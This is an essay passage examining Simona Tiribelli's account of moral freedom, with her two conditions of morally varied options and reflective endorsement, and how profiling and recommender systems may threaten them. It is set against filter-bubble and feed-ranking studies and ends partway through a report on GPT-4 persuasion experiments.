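# Simona Tiribelli on Algorithms, Moral Freedom and Moral Autonomy

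## What Tiribelli means by moral freedom

The Italian philosopher Simona Tiribelli uses "moral freedom" to mean a person's freedom to form her own values and act on them, and so to become a moral agent of her own making. Tiribelli argues that software can damage this freedom by profiling people (inferring their traits, interests or weaknesses from data), filtering what reaches them and recommending what to pick. On her view, such software may interfere with how a person comes to care about one thing over another, even when that person still has thousands of options.

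Tiribelli teaches ethics at the University of Macerata, where she has held a tenure-track post since November 2024. Her *Curriculum Vitae* records a Fulbright fellowship at the MIT Media Lab in 2020 and a doctorate from Macerata in July 2021. She set out the whole argument in her doctoral thesis, *Moral Freedom* (2021), and then in a book, *Moral Freedom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Mimesis International, 2022). Options and moral autonomy are again important in her 2023 book on personal identity, according to Angelo Tumminelli's review, *Simona Tiribelli, Identità personale e algoritmi*. She returned to the argument in Italian in *Libertà morale e intelligenza artificiale* (2024), an article on machine learning and deep learning.

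Tiribelli's thesis grew out of the debate about how algorithms influence people. In 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica had used profiles drawn from Facebook data to target voters, and in February 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned that algorithmic persuasion could affect people's capacity to form opinions and decide independently. Tiribelli thought the debate lacked an adequate concept of what was under threat. Legal scholars mostly discussed freedom of speech and association. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo came closer by writing about keeping people's choices open, but having options is of limited use to someone who never had the chance to work out what she values.

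### A definition in four steps

Tiribelli unpacks the term in a chain, each link explaining the one before:

1. Moral freedom is the freedom and power to become a genuine moral agent.
2. To become one is to develop a genuine moral identity, the character a person builds over time through the values she endorses and acts on.
3. To develop that identity is to develop reasons, values and "ground projects" (the commitments that give a life its direction) of one's own.
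4. To develop those is to choose and act in accordance with the ones she endorses.

Tiribelli considers values genuine when a person has developed them through contact with varied relationships, attachments and practices, and has not merely adopted them under outside pressure, for instance to comply with an authority or the law.

That makes the last link the weak one. Someone can act every day on values she sincerely endorses without ever having encountered any others. She satisfies step four, but it would be odd to conclude that she has developed her values in the sense step three requires. Tiribelli seems aware of the gap, because right after the chain she adds that genuineness depends both on the person's approval and on how morally varied that person's surroundings have been. The chain therefore works as a definition only with the two conditions that come later.

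By "moral freedom", Tiribelli means a power that people can exercise more or less fully depending on their circumstances. Philosophers have often used the term for free will, as in Nicolai Hartmann's 1932 book *Moral Freedom*, but Tiribelli sets the free will debate aside as metaphysics. Nobody can change whether the will is free, but a determinist and a believer in free will could agree that a certain upbringing or news feed had reduced someone's moral freedom in her sense.

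She does borrow from that older literature. M. R. Gabbert wrote in 1927 that an action's moral character lies in the system of values it stands for, which the agent can approve or reject. Myrton Frye added in 1931 that a moral agent must be ready to justify what she did as what she ought to have done. Hartmann described the individual's power to make potential values actual. Tiribelli combines these ideas in her account of moral agency, in which a person approves a value, commits herself to it and then acts on it.

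Tiribelli's account is Kantian, and consequentialists, who judge actions by their effects, will disagree with it. They will say that every action with good or bad effects is already a moral one, whatever the agent was thinking. Tiribelli acknowledges the disagreement but does not try to settle it. She sides with moral constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard, for whom what matters is that the agent herself endorses her reasons. She also expects the objection that human beings are always moral beings, so nothing could take that status away. She answers that she is classifying how people act, not what they are, so a person can fail to act as a moral agent and still keep her moral standing.

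### Interference, including the justified kind

Tiribelli uses Isaiah Berlin's distinction between positive and negative liberty to distinguish two senses of moral freedom. The positive sense, described above, is the power to build a moral identity out of values one endorses. The negative sense is freedom from interference with that power, whether actual or potential, "moral" or "immoral".

Immoral interference is unjust, wrongful or illegitimate, while moral interference is justified because it tracks and respects the interests of the person it affects. Tiribelli counts even moral interference as a loss of freedom, relying on a theory of social freedom by the philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini.

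In *Freedom as independence*, List and Valentini (2016) look for a position between the liberal view of freedom as non-interference and the republican view of freedom as non-domination. The blog essay *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016) locates their theory by two questions. The first is whether freedom requires the absence of constraints only in a person's actual circumstances or across a range of possible ones. The second is whether all constraints count or only morally objectionable ones.

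The standard example for the first question is a slave whose master happens never to interfere. Nothing blocks the slave, yet few people would call him free, since the master could step in at any moment. List and Valentini agree with republicans that freedom has to be robust against this possibility. On the second question they side with the liberals, holding that a just constraint is still a constraint. In their view, calling it "no restriction" because it is just would defy ordinary usage and too easily excuse whoever imposes it.

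Tiribelli illustrates the point with the stay-at-home orders of the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic. Many people thought the orders were morally justified because they contained the spread of the virus. She accepts this justification but insists that the orders still restricted freedom. Policymakers should therefore distinguish among measures that do not limit freedom, wrongful limits that they ought to remove, and justified limits that they must defend and regulate case by case.

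The orders do not quite work as an example of *moral* freedom, because they kept people indoors but did not obviously affect anyone's ability to form values. List and Valentini were writing about freedom to do things, and it is Tiribelli who applies their analysis to the forming of a moral identity. One of her footnotes gives a better example, in which a government allows only television channels of one political orientation. Even if the ideas on those channels really are the better ones, viewers still develop their political outlook from a selection somebody else made. Tiribelli wants the reasons for that selection made public, so that viewers can consider them when deciding what to endorse.

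Tiribelli counts interference as a restriction even when it is justified. This is important to her larger argument because the natural defence of a recommender system (software that predicts what a user will respond to and shows it to her) is that it serves the user's own interests. On Tiribelli's account, the user is owed an explanation however accurate the system is. She would not be owed one by a sufficiently accurate system if interference that tracks a person's interests did not count as a restriction. Tiribelli also has a practical reason for caution, which is that outsiders find it hard to judge a person's interests correctly and often don't make explicit how they have done it.

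The robustness requirement is harder to accept. Somebody *could* interfere with almost anything a person does, so if possibility is enough, unfreedom is everywhere. Tiribelli responds by treating freedom as a matter of degree. She thinks complete moral freedom and its complete absence are both highly unlikely, and she uses the two senses as ideals for comparing one setting with another. This is reasonable, but it implies that a platform able to rearrange what people see restricts their moral freedom somewhat before it has rearranged anything. She does not say how much that possibility should weigh compared with actual interference.

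### The two conditions

Tiribelli names two conditions for exercising moral freedom. The first is the availability of morally heterogeneous options, meaning that a person must be able to choose among options that embody different values and moral reasons. This requires enough exposure to morally varied relationships and social settings. The second is moral autonomy, meaning that she must be the author of her choices through reflective endorsement. She does this by approving, on reflection, a value or reason as a motive for her own action, and she exercises this endorsement on options that her social relations supply.

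Tiribelli is inconsistent about how these conditions relate to moral freedom. In the introduction she writes that an agent is morally free "if and only if" morally heterogeneous options are available, and then uses the same phrase for reflective endorsement. Read literally, this makes each condition sufficient by itself and implies that anyone who meets one also meets the other. In the first chapter she says instead that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that they secure moral freedom only "at a minimum threshold".

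She must mean the second formulation, because she goes on to examine damage to options and damage to autonomy separately, which would make little sense if damage to one always meant damage to the other. This formulation also limits how anyone can use the account. It implies that something has gone wrong with a person's moral freedom if she lacks either condition, but not that she is morally free if she has both.

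### What other accounts would miss

Does anyone need a new concept for this? A hypothetical case from Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, helps to answer that. Someone grows up in an insular religious community. The leaders restrict information, the precepts are narrow, and social roles depend heavily on gender. By adulthood she has absorbed all of it, including the community's view of what a reasonable range of options looks like. Nobody would now stop her from acting as she wishes, and she may even have the money to leave. (Rubel and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real communities from the example.)

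On Berlin's negative conception, a person loses freedom when others use force or threats to constrain what she does. Berlin could object to the leaders' censorship while it lasted, but on his view the adult loses no freedom because no one is interfering any more.

Non-domination, as Pettit called the republican idea in 1997, requires more. Rubel and colleagues illustrate it with a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, but she is still unfree because her vote depends on his goodwill. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes a view on which any degree of domination takes away some freedom. He also prefers the word "independency" to "independence", because the point is not to depend on another's *will*, and nobody is independent of everything. But the adult in the insular community no longer depends on anyone's permission. Neither Pettit's theory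 nor that of List and Valentini, who would also count justified constraints as restrictions on freedom, implies that anything is wrong with her present situation.

Joseph Raz comes closer. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he held that the author of a life needs the mental abilities to form and plan complex intentions, adequate options to choose from, and independence from coercion and manipulation. A person who lacks any of these loses autonomy. Whether the adult has lost it depends mostly on what "adequate" means, and one can read Tiribelli's first condition as an answer. On that reading, a moral agent's options are adequate only if they embody different values and the agent has had enough contact with those values to reason about them. Ten careers that all express the same ideal of womanhood would not be adequate. Tiribelli also disagrees with Raz about independence. She reads him as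 making the autonomous person the sole author of their life, whereas she draws on theories of relational autonomy to argue that people author their lives with materials that others have given them.

Rubel and colleagues offer the closest rival account, in a chapter that came out two months before Tiribelli defended her thesis. They hold that freedom requires "ecological non-domination", which combines the republican condition with what they call quality of agency. By this they mean that a person's beliefs and desires are authentic and competently acquired, from an adequate range of options and with social and political support. So they do count the insular upbringing as a loss of freedom. They also apply the idea to the ride-hailing company Uber, which rewarded drivers with tiers from bronze to platinum for completing enough rides. One driver described doing 94 rides in roughly three days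 and then "always chasing platinum". They argue that the scheme reduces drivers' freedom by putting them in a state where they act against their own basic values. They don't think Uber's default of queuing the next passenger before the current ride ends reduces freedom, since a driver may well have her own reasons to want it.

Tiribelli could accept nearly all of that. Rubel and colleagues treat public health mandates much as she treats the stay-at-home order, as cases where the public interest outweighs a real shortfall in freedom. She also asks where the driver's values came from and whether his surroundings ever offered him others to weigh them against. This substantially extends what can count as unfreedom for Berlin or Pettit, but it only refines the account Rubel and colleagues give. The refinement is useful because a designer or regulator has little to check if the requirement is "an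 adequate range of options", and somewhat more if the options must differ in moral outlook.

### Why moral freedom is worth having

Tiribelli gives five reasons for valuing moral freedom. It lets people give their lives their own moral meaning, which she regards as the distinctive trait of humanity. It also helps people live together, because those who choose their reasons get used to explaining them to one another, which makes mutual understanding easier across cultural differences. Respect for every other value depends on it too, since a person has to commit herself to honesty or fairness before either can guide her conduct.

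The remaining two reasons are more contentious, and they are in tension with each other. One is that moral freedom is an intrinsic good. Tiribelli writes that a world with moral freedom is always better than a world without it, even when people misuse it, because a world in which nobody could do wrong would leave no room for merit or blame.

The other is that moral freedom is an "axiological catalysator", something that amplifies other values. A good act is better, and a bad act worse, if it is freely chosen. Rubel and colleagues credit the idea of freedom as an "axiological catalyst" to the philosopher John Danaher.

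But if freedom makes bad acts worse, a world with enough bad acts in it should be worse for having freedom. In a toy model, freedom has value *f* in itself and multiplies *s*, the total value of what people do, by some *k* greater than 1. The world is worth *f* + *ks* with freedom and *s* without it. The difference is *f* + (*k* − 1)*s*, which is negative when *s* is below −*f*/(*k* − 1). For example, if *f* = 10, *k* = 2 and *s* = −15, the world is worth −20 with freedom and −15 without it.

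Tiribelli might reply that without moral freedom no act is truly good or bad, so the unfree world has no moral total. That reply would weaken her position, because the free world's −20 would then be compared with zero. To defend the word "always", she would have to hold that freedom is so valuable in itself that no amount of freely chosen cruelty could outweigh it, and she gives no argument for that.

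Rubel and colleagues doubt that anyone can coherently explain freedom as intrinsically good. Some people use their freedom to dominate others, and having more options can make a person anxious instead of satisfied. They prefer to say that shortfalls in freedom are bad unless something outweighs them. Tiribelli could fall back on that position and lose little. In practice, she wants anyone who interferes with how people form their values to have to justify it, and this demand requires only that each interference take away something of value.

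## Profiling, filtering and the range of moral options

Tiribelli's first condition for moral freedom is the availability of morally heterogeneous options. A person needs to encounter different values to form her own, because she can only adopt, combine or reject values she has come across. She also needs this exposure to find out whether she would still approve of what she already believes when faced with a serious alternative.

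The number of options matters much less. Suppose Anna is deciding whether to take her ailing father into her home, and she might read either of two social media feeds, each with ten posts from ten different accounts. In the first feed, every post assumes that a good daughter takes her father in, including tips on refitting a bathroom, a tribute to a devoted son and a sermon on honouring one's parents. In the second feed, four posts share that assumption, three defend her claim to a life and career of her own, two put her father's independence first, and one argues that the state should provide the care.

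A common measure of variety is the "effective number" of kinds, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If we sort the posts by account, both feeds score 1/(10 × 0.1²) = 10. If we sort them by the value each post appeals to, the first feed scores 1/1² = 1 and the second scores 1/(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 3.3. Tiribelli proposes no such measure, and people would disagree about how to sort the posts, but it captures the difference she cares about. Anna might take her father in after reading either feed, but after the second she would have weighed that choice against other things worth caring about.

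### How a profile becomes a menu

Companies that profile people start with a goal, such as getting more clicks. In Tiribelli's account, their engineers then collect and clean data and run software that looks for correlations useful for that goal. The data include what people typed in, traces they left behind (such as a fitness band's record of a morning run), and guesses based on comparing them with other people, so a profile is partly based on information about strangers. For example, a lender's software may score an applicant by her postcode, as a proxy for her neighbours' income or race, regardless of her own risk of default.

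The software then assigns each person to a group and filters what that group sees. On Facebook, filtering also affects which of a user's friends see what she posts. The software uses her clicks to keep adjusting her profile.

The user chooses from options selected by somebody else's criteria, which Tiribelli calls "hetero-determination". She gives the example of a group of friends who want a quiet place to talk. They search TripAdvisor for "snack" and are soon comparing photographs of food, though none of them had wanted to eat. They miss the park across the street, where a band is playing.

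This example shows how a menu can replace the question people started with, but it illustrates moral narrowing poorly because a park and a café do not embody rival values. Tiribelli connects such choices to morality by arguing that any piece of information can carry a value and become a reason for acting. That is true of posts about what Anna owes her father, but hardly of most restaurant listings. Her argument is therefore convincing only where the software's groupings roughly match people's moral outlooks, as they plausibly do for news, politics, religion and family life.

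### When the profile is accurate

Tiribelli considers two scenarios. In the first, the profile correctly captures a user's values and goals. On the most generous version of the technology companies' defence, the feed contains what the user would have picked with enough time to look through everything. Tiribelli even grants that the software could keep up as the user's values change.

Tiribelli answers that a selection based on what someone already values leaves out whatever might lead that person to revise those values. If Anna clicks on posts about filial duty, an accurate system will give her the uniform feed. Tiribelli adds, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that people surrounded by others like themselves tend to move towards more extreme versions of their existing views.

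She classes this as moral interference, because it tracks the person's interests and values, so whoever runs the feed must still justify it.

But accuracy alone can't make interference moral in Tiribelli's sense. She says herself that companies build profiles to meet their own goals, and a perfectly accurate profile of Anna can serve only a firm that sells stairlifts. If moral interference has to *respect* a person's interests as well as track them, many accurate feeds won't count as moral. Tiribelli mostly sorts the scenarios by whether the profile is true, but she also needs to ask what the company is using it for.

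### When the profile is wrong

In the second scenario, the profile is wrong about the person, and she may lose more than a varied feed. In Tiribelli's main example, a lender's software classes someone as a bad risk because most of her friends have low credit scores. The lender then refuses her a loan that could have saved her business, bought a house or paid her children's university fees. In another example, an insurer charges someone more for life insurance because her clicks resemble those of people with depression.

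Tiribelli identifies an imbalance of knowledge here, since the lender acts on a description that does not match the applicant. She also identifies an imbalance of power, since the applicant cannot see the assumptions behind the decision and so cannot predict or contest it. Tiribelli calls this interference immoral because it rests on false, irrelevant or biased assumptions.

It is less obvious that a refused loan damages the *first* condition of moral freedom. The applicant may encounter as many different values after the refusal as before it, but she loses a way to act on values she already has, such as her commitment to her children's education. That is also a loss of moral freedom, but a different one from the loss caused by a uniform feed. Tiribelli conflates the two by counting both posts and loans as "options".

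Tiribelli rejects the idea that less accurate profiles would confine people less, because a less accurate system still sorts people into groups and puts more of them in the wrong one. Suppose the software mistakes Anna for someone devoted to her career. She gets ten posts about careers, and the effective number of values in her feed is still one. If a lender uses the same profile, she may also be refused a loan. Reducing accuracy is therefore an unreliable way to add variety. Random errors could add some, but a platform can add it deliberately without getting anyone's profile wrong.

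### Filters, families and how much variety is enough

Nobody could read everything, so some filter is unavoidable. Tiribelli acknowledges research on information overload, in which more information improves people's decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. She replies that the critical issue is how the options are chosen, not how many there are. External systems choose them, using profiles over which the user has little control.

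This reply concedes quite a lot. Newspaper editors and librarians also choose for other people by criteria those people did not set. If outside selection were the whole problem, a library would be as objectionable as a feed. Her stronger complaint concerns the purpose of the selection. A librarian can aim for a varied collection, while a system built to maximise clicks favours variety only if variety attracts clicks.

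Families and schools also narrow people's options, often more thoroughly than any app. Tiribelli accepts that algorithms may not differ much in kind from a family or a neighbourhood. She notes that growing up in a racist family makes a person more likely to become racist, though that person can still reject what they were taught. She distinguishes algorithms by their degree of influence, which she considers extremely high for interconnected systems, and by the use of predictions to steer people towards goals that third parties have set. The second difference is real, but the first is an empirical claim, and parents also have a strong influence on their children.

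She also gives no threshold for the "sufficient" exposure to morally diverse relationships and settings that the thesis requires. She does not say whether Anna's score of 3.3 is enough, or whether one well-argued opposing post is worth more than five bad ones. People can still use the condition to rank two feeds if they agree on how to sort the posts, but a regulator cannot use it to determine when a feed has become too narrow.

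### The evidence on filter bubbles

This matters much less if personalised feeds do not narrow what people encounter. Tiribelli treats the narrowing as established, relying on Eli Pariser's "filter bubbles" and Sunstein's "echo chambers", but her footnotes list two sceptical works. In *Should We Worry About Filter Bubbles?* (2016), Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues found little evidence to justify the worry. Judith Möller and colleagues (2018) tested several recommender systems on news articles and found their recommendations about as diverse as human editors' choices.

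In the largest early experiments, academics worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to change what people saw on Facebook and Instagram, and published the first results in 2023. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users and, for a treatment group, cut content from like-minded sources by about a third over three months. They found that such sources supplied about half of what a typical user saw, but the cut had no measurable effect on eight kinds of political attitude. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one on both platforms, also for three months. This changed what people saw without significantly changing polarization.

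More recent work has not settled the question. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, compared 129 studies and found that the answer depended heavily on the method. Computational studies, and those examining whether similar people cluster together, often supported the echo chamber hypothesis. Surveys and other studies of what people see across all their media tended not to. A person whose contacts on one platform all think alike can still hear other views from television or colleagues.

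An experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues complicates Tiribelli's account in a different way. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), they randomly assigned active users to the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The ranked feed included accounts people did not follow and favoured conservative content and political activists over traditional news outlets. Users who saw it began following conservative activists and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed.

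This supports Tiribelli's claim that a platform's selection can have lasting effects on a person's surroundings. It fits less well with her first scenario, in which the feed encloses people in their existing outlook, because here the platform introduced people to accounts and a slant they had not chosen.

*Counterfactual assessment* also contains a simulation in which users see only accounts they have previously retweeted. Engagement falls on average, and attention spreads more evenly across those accounts. But the simulation measures variety by account, so Anna's ten posts about filial duty would score as well as the mixed ten. In *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, a study of election feeds, Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026) similarly warn that algorithms may create an "illusion of diversity" while increasing partisan exposure.

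Other researchers have changed feeds to try to improve how people regard their opponents. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports an experiment with 9,386 adult social media users, whose browser extension could add, remove or reorder posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. The team tested five ranking systems. According to Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible*, one promoted posts with approval from both parties, and another replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The team found that polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* calls this change small but compares it favourably with earlier experiments.

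The preregistered outcomes included polarization, empathy between groups, support for partisan violence, mental health and political knowledge. These are worth measuring, but none of them measures moral variety, which could fall even as they improve. A feed of posts that both parties like may make people friendlier towards each other by showing them less of what they disagree about. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, a one-week experiment with 1,256 users of X, did not measure moral variety either. It changed how many hostile posts people saw, then measured their feelings towards the other party and emotions such as anger and sadness.

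Tiribelli also cannot assume that people who encounter opposing values will reflect on them. In 2018 Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted opposing political views, and Republicans who did so became more conservative. Other experiments have found that such exposure reduces hostility. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) offers one possible explanation. In its simulations, more varied exposure reduces divisions when people move towards the views they encounter, but can deepen them when people move away. None of the model's parameters come from data, so it shows only that both outcomes are possible.

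A direct test of Tiribelli's first condition would sort posts by the values they appeal to, vary the mix people see, and check whether they could explain and weigh the alternatives. The experiments above did not do this. They show that platforms can alter what people encounter, and sometimes whom they follow, but not that personalised feeds generally leave people with too few values to choose from. A null result on political attitudes doesn't refute Tiribelli either, since Anna could keep her opinion while gaining or losing the chance to test it.

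### From individuals to societies

Tiribelli has since extended the argument beyond the individual. *Who Decides What Online and Beyond* (Tiribelli, 2023) examines how predictive systems affect the preconditions of free choice for individuals and groups, in the short and long term. *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress* (Tiribelli, 2024) examines what happens to a society's ability to improve its morality.

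Tiribelli borrows her account of moral progress from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell. On this account, large moral changes such as the abolition of slavery depend on many people being able to examine the moral rules they follow and revise or abandon them. For this, people need technology that spreads ideas, freedom to discuss them, and communication that isn't under concentrated control. Many must also know that other societies do things differently and be used to giving reasons that don't simply appeal to authority or tradition.

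Tiribelli argues that personalised systems weaken these conditions by surrounding people with others who think like them. When their views are challenged less often, people get less practice at demanding and giving reasons, and over time they may lose the skill. She calls this "moral reasoning deskilling". Groups may likewise become more rigid and less able to cooperate with outsiders, which could undo a society's moral gains.

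The feeds from Anna's case help show why the collective problem is distinct. If half the population reads only about filial duty and the other half only about personal independence, the society contains both values but no individual has to compare them. A regulator who looked only at the total range of content would see nothing wrong. But Tiribelli offers no measurements of deskilling, and her starting point rests on the same disputed literature on filter bubbles.

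Like-minded groups can also produce moral progress. One of Tiribelli's examples of progress is the concept of sexual harassment, which let people recognise and describe an injustice. Miranda Fricker recounts, in a book Tiribelli cites, that women in the United States arrived at the term in the 1970s after meeting to share similar experiences at work. A feed that brought such women together might have looked morally uniform and still helped them see something their wider society had missed. They then had to persuade people outside the group, and the separation Tiribelli fears would have done the most harm at that stage.

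## Recommendations and the endorsement of one's own reasons

A varied feed gives Anna several values, but she still has to weigh them. Tiribelli calls this step reflective endorsement, and it is the subject of her second condition, moral autonomy.

Tiribelli takes the idea from Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Anna may want both to take her father in and to keep her evenings to herself. Neither wish settles what she ought to do. When she reflects and approves one of them as a reason, she turns it into a rule for her conduct. Tiribelli thinks people build their moral identities out of such approvals.

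Communitarian and feminist philosophers have objected that this account portrays people as too solitary. Anna reflects in a language she learned from others, with ideas about daughters and fathers that she didn't invent. Liberals such as Will Kymlicka reply that a person can examine her ties piece by piece, without stepping back from all of them at once. Tiribelli borrows from both sides, keeping endorsement but denying that it requires full independence. She therefore calls moral autonomy "self-relational determination".

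Some theorists of relational autonomy hold that relationships help people become autonomous, while others hold that relationships are part of what autonomy is. In Tiribelli's thesis, relationships contribute mostly by supplying the options, and Anna still does the endorsing by herself.

### Ubuntu and the limits of rational choice

Tiribelli later took the relational element further. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Sabelo Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) argue that the principle of autonomy in AI ethics is flawed because it equates autonomy with rational self-determination. They say this liberal idea misses many harms, especially those that continue the legacy of colonialism. They propose rethinking autonomy using relational theories from moral philosophy and from Ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through other people. Mhlambi had already argued in *From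 Rationality to Relationality* (2020) that automated decision systems do harm by violating this relational personhood.

An example from Tiribelli's *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* (2023) helps show what the liberal idea leaves out. Many US hospitals used software that judged patients' need for special care by their past medical spending, which is traditionally lower among Black patients. A patient the software passed over may have reasoned well about her health, and nobody interfered with her deliberation. Her autonomy is therefore intact on any account that considers only deliberation, even though she has less power to act on what she decided.

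*Inequalities* raises a difficulty for the thesis, though. Tiribelli lists reflective endorsement there among the features of the limited Western view and reports the objection that oppression may already have tainted people's reflective judgements. Suppose Anna grew up believing that a daughter's plans count for less than a son's. She reads the mixed feed, thinks hard, and sincerely approves of giving up her job. She seems to meet both the thesis's conditions, but on the relational view she may only be rationalising what her family taught her.

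Tiribelli could reply that the two conditions are only a minimum, but then something else must also be necessary. *Inequalities* mentions social support, recognition and, from Ubuntu, solidarity, but doesn't explain how any of these would repair a tainted judgement. According to the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), appeals to Ubuntu in AI ethics often stay at the level of shared values, except in work on autonomy, consent and privacy. Tiribelli has since turned to Indigenous ideas of personhood and identity in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance* (2026).

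### From a soft constraint to a hard one

The thesis's argument about recommender systems relies on the simpler account, in which endorsement is the "last call" for a person's moral freedom. It runs as follows:

1. Whoever limits a person's options imposes only a soft constraint, because she can still refuse everything on offer.
2. A recommender system also infers what drives her choices, including her fears, illnesses and weaknesses, from her behaviour and that of similar users.
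3. Content aimed at a weakness can set off an emotional response that suspends her reflective endorsement.
4. That content then causes her choice, when it should have been a possible motive for her to approve or reject.
5. The system has therefore imposed a hard constraint and, in effect, chosen for her.

Tiribelli means what psychologists call primary emotions: fear, joy, anger, sadness, interest and disgust. People share these with animals and very young children. Guilt, shame and pride are secondary because they require some socialisation and an idea of what is good. Tiribelli thinks a response driven by a primary emotion can bypass a person's values because it requires no such idea.

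In Tiribelli's main example, a woman searches Google for how people with cancer feel, and her phone's location data place her at a hospital. A system compares her with similar users and infers that she is ill. It then shows her, across her devices, items that those users have clicked, labelled as relevant to her. These might include harsh pictures of a patient undergoing treatment and information about the right to withdraw from care. She used to oppose euthanasia and assisted suicide, but the pictures frighten her into stopping treatment.

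This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the pictures get 60 clicks per 1,000 showings and a leaflet on managing side effects gets 20. A system that maximises clicks will favour the pictures, whether people click out of curiosity or terror. Tiribelli also imagines deliberate cases, such as a drug company that targets psychiatric patients to sell more antidepressants. These cases are all hypothetical, and she does not report a real patient who abandoned treatment in this way.

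### Why she calls it a push

Several writers on AI ethics describe recommendations as nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized this term for changes in how options are presented that steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. For example, putting fruit at eye level in a canteen encourages people to choose it but still lets them choose cake.

Tiribelli gives three reasons against comparing recommendations to nudges. First, personalised systems make some options effectively unavailable, while a nudge leaves them all available. Second, a nudge should serve a person's long-term goals, but a recommender usually serves short-term ones, such as satisfying the curiosity that leads to a click. Third, a recommendation can suspend a person's endorsement of their own reasons, whereas a nudge should leave their autonomy intact. Tiribelli therefore calls the recommendation a "push".

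The first two grounds apply to plenty of feeds, but they don't amount to a hard constraint. A patient who sees only frightening pictures can still ring her doctor, and someone can give in to a curiosity she fully endorses. Only the suspension of endorsement would make the recommendation a push in the sense Tiribelli needs, and she still has to show that this ever happens.

### How a false profile makes itself true

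Tiribelli calls the overall threat "algorithmic predeterminism". Traditional predeterminism is the view that events are already settled, so human action cannot change them. In her version, algorithms bind people's choices to predicted profiles to meet goals that others have set in advance. The term covers both the narrowing of options and the suspension of endorsement.

A person can come to follow a recommendation even when the prediction behind it is wrong. Tiribelli describes someone who dislikes crime series. Her channels show little else, her friends discuss them, and the news reports that they carry a political message she cares about. Eventually she starts watching them.

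The error can be hard to detect from a user's choices. Suppose a viewer likes comedies four times as much as crime series, so she would pick crime 20% of the time from an even mix. A system wrongly profiles her as a crime fan and fills 90% of her menu with crime. If she picks in proportion to both her taste and each genre's share of the menu, crime gets a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and comedy gets 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so she now picks crime 0.9/1.3 ≈ 69% of the time. Anyone who counts her choices will conclude that the profile was right, though her taste hasn't changed.

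The system's designers could catch this mistake by comparing how often she picks comedies with how often they are shown to her, since she still picks a comedy four times as readily whenever one appears. They can't make this comparison if the menu contains no comedies. This is a good reason to worry about false profiles, and it doesn't depend on strong emotions or on anyone losing the ability to reflect.

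Tiribelli accepts that the threat comes in degrees, but "predeterminism" is still a strong word for it, because it suggests something closer to fate. The viewer picks a comedy 31% of the time, and nobody decided beforehand that she should watch crime. The company had fixed only the goal of getting people to watch.

In Tiribelli's other example, a woman recovering from anorexia is trying, day by day, to stop looking at images of thin models. Her searches mark her as interested in weight loss, so the system shows her diet products and more such images. Her profile leaves out her commitment to getting well because it isn't useful for selling diet products. This case is also hypothetical, but it assumes less than the cancer case. Tiribelli describes how repeated exposure gradually changes the woman's beliefs and values, which could happen while she reflects on every step.

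### Does emotion switch reflection off?

Tiribelli's defence of the soft constraint makes the hard one more difficult to establish. She says people can *always* say yes or no to an option, whatever their biology, upbringing or surroundings, and adds that moral progress would otherwise be hard to explain. If "always" is literally true, no recommendation can suspend that power. If strong fear can suspend it, then presumably a frightening parent or preacher can too, and some of the influences she calls soft are actually hard constraints. She would do better to say that people can usually refuse an option, but that certain conditions can temporarily take away this power.

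Fear could plausibly make someone click before she has thought about it, but stopping cancer treatment usually takes longer, and the patient may talk to doctors and relatives or lie awake reconsidering. For the pictures to *cause* her decision in Tiribelli's sense, they would have to keep her from reflecting throughout that time. Tiribelli does stress that the targeting is relentless. But if the pictures influence the patient over several weeks, they may well do so by changing what she thinks about her treatment, and then she may endorse her decision.

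Emotion can also inform reflection. A patient may learn from her fear how much suffering she is willing to accept. The information about withdrawing from care could also be what Tiribelli's *first* condition requires, because this patient has always opposed ending life early and the option embodies a different value. Whether the information helps or harms her seems to depend more on how it reaches her and whether she has time to think than on whether it moves her.

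Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, are less worried about recommendations in general. (Giovanola was one of Tiribelli's thesis supervisors.) They ask whether recommendations might be just the online equivalent of word of mouth, and point out that autonomy has never required freedom from every outside influence. If a friend tells Anna about a support group for carers and she joins, the choice is no less hers. Recommendations might even support autonomy by removing irrelevant options for someone who feels overwhelmed.

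They see the danger in systems that override what users want, particularly by deceiving them or exploiting their cognitive weaknesses. They also separate a person's actual autonomy from her right to have others respect it. A phishing scam that fools nobody leaves its targets as autonomous as before, but it still wrongs them. This distinction would help Tiribelli, because a company that aims frightening content at sick people may violate their right to that respect even if they all scroll past it unaffected.

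### What experiments on persuasion have measured

Two large studies from 2025 tested whether personal data make AI systems more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or the language model GPT-4 online. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent's side after the debate were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a human without them. Without the facts, GPT-4 did about as well as the humans.

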